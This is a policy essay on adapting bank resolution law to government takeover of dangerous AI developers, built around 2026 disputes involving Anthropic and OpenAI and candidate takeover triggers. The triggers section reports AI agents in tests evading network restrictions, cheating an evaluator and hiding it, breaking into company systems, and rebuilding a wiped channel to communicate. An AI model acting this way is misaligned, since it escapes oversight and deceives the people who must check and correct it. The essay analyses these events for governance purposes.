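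Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon had an arguable case for demanding the existing model on new contract terms, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain Claude, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the statute does not clearly let the government order one. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech. New Consensus would use the same allocation power to transfer a failing developer's computing power and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech, so its plan would face similar uncertainty unless Congress settled the point in the new act.

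The threat lasted three days. Anthropic refused the terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth chose the supply chain designation over the Defense Production Act (Good Morning America, *Trump orders US government to cut ties with Anthropic*, 2026). Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a risk to national defence and the other as indispensable.

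The designation led to two court cases under different statutes. In August, a judge in Northern California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in the other case (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic waited about six months for each ruling, whereas Title II gives a court 24 hours to rule.

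Anyone who wants to give the government a takeover power has to take this episode into account. Hegseth was trying to remove limits on how the military could use a model, and an official might use a safety law for the same purpose if its takeover trigger were broad enough.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models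 for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

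Both grounds were legally doubtful. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three advisory opinions it had issued since 2009 suggested otherwise and Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could do the same. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says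 Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the risk, but the government did not publish its evidence when it acted, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power for their research.

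Lutnick's order resembled a bank resolution in that a single official acted on a Friday evening and the company complied within hours. But the order stopped a service instead of preserving it and gave the government no way to run it. For two weeks it also shut out foreign employees who might have helped fix the problem. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

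### The limits on GPT-5.6

The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first request that an American AI company restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

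No law required OpenAI to agree to a staggered release. On June 2 Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary system for testing models up to 30 days before release, but that system did not exist yet. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead sent the government the names of customers and received feedback on them. The limited release began on June 26. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026), it ended on July 9, when OpenAI released the model to everyone with the administration's approval, after technical tests and talks with the company's executives.

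OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, which must have made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

OpenAI rated the model below its highest level of cybersecurity risk. The model had found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one. The government evidently set a lower threshold, but officials had published no criteria, so the next developer could not know what it was. They also offered no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

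### Proposals and interventions compared

The table shows which parts of a bank resolution regime each proposal or intervention had.

| Part of the regime | New Consensus | Schneier and Sanders | Defense Production Act threat | Export controls on Anthropic | Limits on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New statute, not enacted | Not specified | Existing statute, largely untested for this use | Existing statute, used in a new way | None; a request |
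| Trigger | Insolvency | Rejection by investors | None set in advance; Anthropic kept its contract restrictions | None set in advance; a report that users could bypass safeguards | None set in advance; "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who decides | A council designates companies; nobody named for the takeover decision | Not specified | Defense Secretary | Commerce Secretary | White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary involved |
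| Advance plan | Conversion plan | None | None | None | None; testing system unfinished |
| Power to run the company | Yes | Yes, as owner | No | No | No |
| Continuity of service | Main purpose | Intended, but no method given | Not addressed | No; both models went offline | Wider release delayed |
| Funding | Levies on the AI industry, rates not given | Public money, source not given | None | None | None |
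| Review by a court | Not described | Not described | Ordinary lawsuit possible, but no order issued | Ordinary lawsuit | No appeal process |
| How it ends | Permanent public ownership | Permanent public ownership | Dropped after three days for a supply chain designation | Withdrawn after 18 days | Full release after 13 days |

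## How a dangerous AI developer differs from a failing bank

A failing bank endangers the public because it is running out of money, whereas an AI developer does so through what its models can do. Those same abilities attract customers and investors, so the most dangerous developer may also be one of the richest. In that case, a law copied from Title II would give the government no grounds for taking it over.

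### Solvency and danger

Whether a developer can pay its debts is a separate question from whether its models could do severe harm that it can't or won't prevent. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Insolvent | Solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Character.AI in October 2026 | Anthropic from July 2026, after the government withdrew its export controls |
| Dangerous | A developer whose model causes a disaster and whose customers and lenders then leave (hypothetical) | Anthropic in June 2026, in the government's view |

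Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. By the filing, Disney was offering $20 million to license some of its intellectual property, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The family of a user who had killed himself had sued the company. Character.AI partly blamed its legal costs for the bankruptcy, but told the court that the business would have been unsustainable anyway. The harms to users were serious, but stopping them did not require a government takeover, and the case supports the Open Markets Institute's view that ordinary bankruptcy can handle an AI company. Character.AI had lost some of its value before the filing because Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology, McKim (2026) reports in *What this bankruptcy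 says about AI startups*. A resolution authority could have the same problem with a larger developer if key staff left while officials were preparing a takeover.

No frontier AI developer has yet been both insolvent and dangerous, but one easily could be. *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh 2026) reports that Anthropic approached its share offering with nearly $901 billion in infrastructure commitments. Suppose a developer with commitments on that scale releases a model that criminals use to black out several cities. Customers leave, lenders refuse new loans, and victims sue for more than the company owns. Insurance would not cover the shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the upper limit of commercial cover at $20 billion.

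A bank-style authority could take over an AI developer on the usual ground that it cannot pay its debts. The shareholders would have little left to lose. But the FDIC's least-cost rule would be a poor guide to selling the company, because the highest bidder might be the wrong owner for a dangerous model.

Bank resolution regimes are built mainly for firms that are about to run out of money, although supervisors can sometimes close a bank before it is insolvent. This makes a solvent but dangerous AI developer the hard case. In June 2026 the government issued an order treating Anthropic as such a developer, although Anthropic disputed the danger. The government withdrew the order eighteen days later. Anthropic's accounts would have given an authority no reason to act on either date.

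### Owners with something to lose

Santander paid €1 for Banco Popular, and HSBC paid £1 for SVB's British subsidiary. By contrast, Anthropic's share offering and private placement in November implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors, even after lowering its target. The owners of such a company have good reason to fight a takeover and the money to do it. If the government took their shares, it would probably owe them close to the market price, whereas bank law entitles owners only to what they would have received in a liquidation.

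The emergency itself might destroy much of this value. Schiff (2026) writes in *No AI company is too big to fail* that a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and its former chief executive cost the sector $500 billion in six days. But a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose nine-tenths of its value and still be worth $150 billion.

A better reply is that the government needs to control the company but does not have to own it. The June order took two models offline without touching Anthropic's shares. Singh notes that the investors who bought those shares in November did not get control of the company either. A conservator could run a developer for a few months and then hand it back, and the shareholders would keep their shares throughout. They would probably still sue, but over a temporary loss of control instead of the loss of the whole company.

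### Stopping a service and recalling a copy

Bank resolution succeeds if customers can use the bank on Monday. In an AI emergency, the authority might have to switch off a model, cutting off everyone who depended on it. Anthropic objected in June that the government was recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

An authority would rarely have to stop everything, which reduces the conflict. The June order left Anthropic's other models running. Bank resolution also involves choosing which activities to keep, close or sell, and an authority could make the same choice for each of a developer's models. Even an offline model needs protection from theft, which requires staff, security systems and suppliers to keep working. An authority would therefore need much of the same arrangements to secure a model it had shut down as it would to keep a bank operating.

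Switching off a public service might also leave the danger in place. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, while most regulation applies only at release. Mehta proposes working groups of government evaluators and outside experts, which would agree in advance on emergency measures such as cutting a model off from networks and revoking access to it. The government could order a company to take these steps, but unless it controlled the company, it would have to trust the managers to carry them out, which is one of the best arguments for having a takeover power.

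A takeover cannot recall stolen copies of the model weights. A court can cancel a transfer of a bank's loans, but a thief who has copied the weights to another country can keep running the model whatever an American court decides. A bank run is the closest equivalent in banking. The FDIC could not bring back the $40 billion that depositors withdrew from SVB the day before it closed, so it took over what was left.

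A takeover would be most useful before a theft, when the authority could still secure the weights. After a theft, the authority could protect the developer's newer models, and the staff who built the stolen model could help others defend against it. If the developer had published the weights, a takeover would affect only the developer's future models.

### Rivals that carry on

When the FDIC sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase, the customers moved to a competitor and the emergency was over. The customers of a seized AI developer would also move to competitors, but this would not end the emergency if the competitors' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic raised this point in June, when it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government.

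*A frontier AI company should shut down* is more optimistic about what the loss of one company could achieve, though it concerns a voluntary closure. It argues that governments and other developers would find the danger harder to ignore if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared its product might kill everyone. Commenters were sceptical. One imagined a rival's chief executive announcing the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut down, and inviting investors to back a company with a better safety technique. A seizure might affect rivals more than a voluntary closure, because the government could seize them next.

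Mehta would instead apply safety requirements to all the leading developers and tighten them when capabilities advance quickly, much as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a credit boom. One reason is that a technique for getting around one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. Zhang argued that taking over one firm at a time has the same weakness in banking.

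A takeover is better suited to a danger specific to one company, such as a compromised training run or managers who ignore warnings that others heed. Trout explains that as more developers act independently, it becomes more likely that one of them will misjudge the risk and do something harmful, even if they all mean well. Stopping that developer would help even if the others carried on.

### A government that wants the model

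The FDIC has no use for a failed bank and tries to sell it quickly, but a government might want to keep a frontier model for its armed forces or intelligence services. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research of any developer that tried to close. Another put the chances of this at about even, and doubted that the government could build an organisation as good at AI development as the existing companies. These are guesses, but the Pentagon had already threatened to make Anthropic adapt its model for military use. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the June order then surprised analysts and technology experts.

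Congress could limit what the authority may do with a company it controls. It could forbid the authority to retrain a model for military use or give the model to another agency, and it could set a deadline for returning the company, as Title II does for bridge companies. It could also deny the takeover power to any agency that manages government shareholdings, because those shareholdings create their own conflicts of interest.

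These limits would give the courts something to enforce and the company's staff a reason to cooperate. But outsiders could not easily find out whether an intelligence service had kept a copy of the weights, and any copy would still work after the company was returned to its owners. Bank law has no tested safeguard against this, because a government gains little by secretly keeping a copy of a bank's records.

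### Supervision without a charter

In return for a charter and deposit insurance, a bank lets examiners inspect its books and accepts that the authorities may close it. AI developers have no comparable bargain with the US government. Mehta notes that two federal bodies might receive reports of AI incidents: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Neither can require companies to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

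The lack of a charter is a smaller legal obstacle than the lack of information. In Title II, Congress already created a power to take over financial companies that have no bank charter or insured deposits. But the government has less time to learn about a dangerous AI developer. Examiners may know a bank for years before it fails, whereas the June order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a model that had been public for only three days.

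The government also has things that developers want. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that they depend on favourable treatment in building permits, electricity supply and the law on data use. The government has already used export licences to bargain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that when the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, Anthropic agreed to search for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. But officials won these promises only after shutting down two products, which is a poor way to begin a supervisory relationship.

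Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suggests an arrangement closer to the one for nuclear power. The government would require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they owned together, and the insurer would monitor their safety. American nuclear operators must belong to an institute that inspects their plants before they can buy a policy from the insurer they jointly own. They set up both organisations only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Such an insurer could give a resolution authority some of the information that bank examiners provide, but it could not take over a company itself.

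### Whether AI developers can expect a rescue

AI developers may already have a form of insurance that they do not pay for. Trout uses "charity hazard" to describe a company taking less care because it expects the government to bear part of the cost of a disaster. This problem arises only if the disaster would be large enough to force a government response and the industry is too important for the government to lose. Trout thinks the threats that experts describe, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, are large enough. Both Republican and Democratic administrations increasingly treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

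The government might help without a bailout, by containing the damage, paying victims, or giving the company favourable loans and contracts so that it recovers faster. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible relied on public emergency services, but Trout's brief look at the evidence suggests that they received little other help. A disaster could lead to harsh regulation instead of a rescue, and a developer that expected this would have more reason to be careful.

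Leicht is concerned with financial failure, particularly OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a "federal backstop" in an interview. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and Sam Altman backed away from the idea. Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim was to secure a rescue. The impression that the government would not let it fail was already valuable, because it reassured investors and made politicians reluctant to withdraw support for the industry. This gives a developer a reason to sign deals with as many large companies and foreign governments as it can, since each partner then has a stake in its survival.

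Leicht also explains why there might be no rescue. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would cast doubt on claims that AI is strategically vital. AI is unpopular with voters. Much of the investment is committed to data centres that nobody has built yet, and other companies could use the ones that exist.

That last point may understate the danger to lenders. Schiff, a Democratic senator, writes that smaller infrastructure companies have borrowed billions against chips, data centres and future lease payments, and that banks, insurers and pension funds are helping to finance the expansion. The data centres would survive a crash, but the borrowers might be unable to repay, which would give the lenders a strong case for a rescue.

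Schiff wants Congress to rule out a bailout now. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) makes the political case for Democrats to refuse one. But as Trout argues, a government cannot credibly promise to let an industry fail if the wider economy depends on it. A resolution regime would make the promise more believable, because the government could keep a developer's services running while its shareholders lost their money. However, the regime could also weaken the promise if it designated some developers as systemically important, as New Consensus and Mehta both propose. Investors might take the designation as a sign that the government would always rescue those developers.

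The same dependence protects a solvent but dangerous developer. If hospitals, government departments and the stock market all rely on one company, officials will be reluctant to switch off its models, and its managers can take that reluctance into account when deciding how much to spend on safety.

### Which functions carry over

The parts of bank resolution that give an authority control apply best to AI developers. A government dealing with a dangerous developer would need a quick way to replace its managers, advance knowledge of its systems and key staff, a way to keep its suppliers, and a deadline for ending public control. None of these depends on the company being short of money. The aim of keeping services running also applies, provided the authority may stop the dangerous ones.

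The parts of bank resolution law that allocate losses suit only an insolvent developer. Bail-in restores lost capital, which would not make a rich company's dangerous model any safer. A quick sale to a competitor, which ended the crises at Banco Popular, First Republic and Credit Suisse, could give a dangerous model to a company with no better safeguards. Bank law also has no remedy for copied weights or for a government that wants to keep the model. Above all, a law for solvent developers could not use insolvency as its trigger, so it would need a test of danger that officials could apply quickly and a court could review.

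## The triggers that would start a takeover

Bank law has two ways of deciding when the state should step in. Title II and EU law leave the decision to officials, who must first make certain findings. A separate set of American rules, called prompt corrective action, requires regulators to take a series of steps as a bank's capital ratio falls, while the bank is still solvent. A law for AI developers could copy either design, but a developer's capital doesn't indicate how dangerous its models are.

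### Votes, findings and a day in court

Title II requires broad agreement before the FDIC can act. At least two-thirds of the serving members of the Federal Reserve Board, and two-thirds of the FDIC's board, must vote to recommend a takeover. If the group's largest American subsidiary is a securities dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in the FDIC's place. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, the Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and make seven findings:

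- The company is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure, and its resolution under ordinary law, would seriously harm American financial stability.
- No viable private alternative would prevent the default.
- The effect on creditors, trading partners and shareholders is appropriate, given what the takeover would do for financial stability.
- The takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and the risk-taking it might encourage.
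- A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that is subject to such an order.
- The company meets the legal definition of a financial company.

A company is in default or in danger of it if it has filed for bankruptcy or probably soon will, if losses are likely to use up nearly all its capital, if it owes more than it owns, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due.

If the company's board objects, the Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington under seal. Under the U.S. Code, the judge can reject the petition only if the finding that the company is in default, or that it is a financial company, was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that gives officials wide discretion. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. If the judge rejects it, the Secretary can correct it and file again at once. The company may appeal,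 but no court can suspend the takeover in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison.

The judge therefore reviews the two findings that depend most on financial accounts, but does not consider whether the failure would threaten financial stability. An AI law could not separate the questions as neatly, because the main one would be whether a model is dangerous. A judge would have to answer that in a day, from technical evidence that experts dispute.

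The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) sets three conditions for resolving a bank. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, there must be no reasonable prospect that private or supervisory measures would prevent the failure in time, and resolution must be in the public interest. The European Central Bank normally decides whether the bank is failing or likely to fail, and the Single Resolution Board judges the other two conditions. To prevent delay, the board can tell the central bank that it intends to assess the first condition itself, and can do so if the central bank has not made the assessment within three days. The European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, then have 24 hours to object.

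An EU bank can count as "failing" without being short of money, for example if it breaches its licence conditions seriously enough to justify withdrawing the licence. AI developers have no such licence, but a law that created one could make a similar breach grounds for takeover.

European lawmakers have since concluded that the public interest test was too hard to meet. According to Freshfields' *New Resolution Rules for EU Banks* (2026), authorities seldom used the regime, and governments handled smaller failures with national measures that relied on taxpayers. Under the old test, ordinary insolvency took precedence if it would meet the aims of resolution equally well. From May 2028, when insolvency would put any of those aims at risk, it will take precedence only if it would achieve them better. A very demanding trigger in an AI law could likewise lead officials to avoid the law and improvise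 with export controls, as they did in June 2026.

### Prompt corrective action

Prompt corrective action applies to insured banks. The table, based on the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), gives two of the ratios regulators use. A bank that falls short on any one of them drops to the lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio (core capital as a share of total assets) | What follows |
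|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Some limits on how the bank attracts deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must also take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
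| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless regulators document a better course |

A bank with $100 billion in assets reaches the last category when it still has $2 billion of equity. Regulators can put off the receivership for 90 days at a time. If the bank is still in that category after about nine months, they must appoint a receiver unless it meets strict conditions, including profits or rising earnings, and the heads of its regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable. The duty to act is automatic, but officials choose which steps to take and must explain any delay in writing.

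The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver or conservator to reduce the risk of loss to its insurance fund, though it seldom does. Several of the grounds for appointing one concern the bank's conduct, such as hiding records, refusing an inspection or wilfully violating a cease-and-desist order. These would suit AI developers better than any capital ratio, because a court can establish that a company refused an inspection without deciding how dangerous its model is.

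### What numbers and officials get wrong

Capital ratios can react too late. SVB closed two days after it announced its losses, while the rules give an undercapitalised bank 45 days just to write a plan. Banks also have an incentive to make their ratios look better than they are. Mehta describes how they chose favourable assumptions when modelling their own risks, until international standards limited the benefit. A bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets must now be at least 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives.

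Officials can weigh things that no ratio captures, but they may also wait too long or act for the wrong reasons. Zhang's account of March 2023 shows how fear can push them away from their own plans. The June 2026 order against Anthropic raised a different worry, that officials may have had improper motives. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to take down its models. Amazon had gone to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive issued a week before the order required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over such limits. Without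 a published test, officials could not easily show that the order was unrelated to that dispute.

Stock exchanges avoid both problems by halting trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach to AI, because people write such rules when they are calm. But seizing a company by mistake does far more damage than halting trading unnecessarily, so an automatic trigger makes more sense for an inspection or a pause than for a takeover.

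### Four candidate triggers

Insolvency is the easiest trigger to write. Congress could reuse most of Title II's definition of default and replace the finding about financial stability with one about essential services or the security of the model weights. Testing whether a developer can pay its debts as they fall due is better than testing whether it owes more than it owns. If the law counted long-term infrastructure commitments as debts, a company like Anthropic might fail the second test while paying every bill on time.

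Theft of the weights is a definite event, but the rules for reporting it were not written to start a takeover. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so stealing a model and keeping it for later would not meet the definition. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the companies that sign it five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights. Either deadline would be too slow for an authority that hoped to intervene before the theft was complete. A better trigger would be a serious security weakness that the company could not or would not fix. Developers have already promised some of what this would require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group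 that tests AI models, found commitments to protect the weights in eleven of twelve companies' policies.

Loss of control over a system is harder to recognise. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used to communicate, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A trigger based on loss of control would therefore have been useless to an authority in May. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases of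 its models breaking into real organisations' systems.

California's definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury and, separately, some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. It also says that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

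Triggering a takeover when a model crosses a capability threshold would let the government act before any harm occurs. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and commitments to halt development under certain conditions in eight. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, for example, is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's. California requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds, and the EU code requires measurable risk tiers, but each company still sets its own thresholds and can change them. Mehta points out that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

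Even a shared threshold would be a poor trigger for a takeover by itself, because developers expect their models to cross such thresholds and plan to add safeguards when they do. The authority would also need evidence that the safeguards had failed, or that the company had continued without them.

### Blocking a model before seizing a company

On June 10, 2026, two days before the export controls, Anthropic proposed a power that falls short of a takeover. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a dangerous model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the legal test would be a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to global revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the decision to rest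 on an outside assessment, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). He would limit the power to risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, with safeguards against political favouritism.

OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. It would require federal testing before release, but the testers could not block a model, and the company could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that such a requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the testing agency had enough staff to keep up.

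*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, contains the most detailed design for an emergency order. Senior officials in named offices could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it from service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

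This reverses the rule in Title II, under which the takeover goes ahead if the court does not rule. ARI's version protects the company more but puts everyone else at greater risk if the danger is real and the judge is slow. It makes sense for a pause, which the government can order again if new evidence appears. In a takeover, it could force officials to hand back a company while they are still replacing its managers.

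None of these proposals would let the government run a developer. But a blocking power could work like the early steps of prompt corrective action, with a takeover as the last step. A developer that obeyed a blocking order would keep control of its business. If it defied the order, hid evidence or could not secure the blocked model, the authority would have grounds for a takeover, and a court could check them.

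### Mehta's formula

Mehta offers the closest thing to a capital ratio for AI. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, and its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect. Both A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the industry's most autonomous model for A and its most widely deployed model for R.

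In Mehta's example, a company uses a model as an internal research agent. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model's autonomy is 0.70 and its reach 0.15. Multiplying these gives a score of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Because the company disclosed only part of what the model can do, the regulator instead uses the top of the plausible range for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the incomplete disclosure pushes the model over the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

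Two other measures determine how tightly the regulator restricts the model. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make it misbehave, with less weight for hours from testers who work for the company or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, below the floor of 1,000. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the model scores 0.62, below the floor of 0.75. The company must then isolate the model from most networks, stop it writing to production software, and bring in independent evaluators before giving it more users or tools.

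Mehta combines trailing measures with forward-looking triggers. The trailing measures cover the previous few weeks or quarters and set the basic level of control, so a company gains little by looking good on a single day. A forward-looking trigger, such as a model crossing a danger threshold declared in advance, tightens the controls immediately.

This is a sensible way to decide how closely to watch a model, but it would work less well as a trigger for a takeover. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's leaders, so a model's score falls when a competitor releases something more autonomous, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The score also depends on the model's current reach. If thieves stole the model in the example and spread it as widely as any in the industry, its reach would rise from 0.15 to 1 and its score would rise almost sevenfold, but by then it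 would be too late for a takeover to help. Mehta would re-score models whose reach changes and set a minimum reach value for the most capable ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mehta also concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit and that the ratios could give false assurance.

### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They would measure ability by perplexity, a simpler yardstick that captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

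Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company could keep its model's text prediction just short of the limit and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at breaking into computers.

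Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but the objection does not depend on trusting Anthropic, because any developer could do this. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That also counts against triggers based on raw compute. Mehta's formula would avoid the problem only if its measure of "effective" compute fully counted gains from better algorithms, which outsiders would find hard to estimate.

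### How many alarms would be real

Even an honestly run test produces false alarms, and real dangers may be rare enough for the false alarms to outnumber them. Suppose that 2 percent of assessments involve a real danger, and that a test detects 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Out of 10,000 assessments, the test would correctly flag 180 of the 200 that involve a real danger and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 that do not. Only about 27 percent of the 670 alarms would be real.

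The authority could require a second, independent test of equal accuracy to confirm each alarm. That test would confirm 162 of the 180 real alarms and about 25 of the 490 false ones, so about 87 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. But the authority would miss 38 of the 200 real dangers instead of 20, or 19 percent instead of 10.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that each company's most capable models should undergo regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, because companies will rush any check that delays a release. Quarterly assessments of five developers would total 20 a year. At the error rates above, a government that acted on a single positive test would wrongly seize a leading AI company about once a year. Requiring two positive tests would reduce that to about once in 20 years, but the government would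 miss a real danger about every 13 years instead of every 25.

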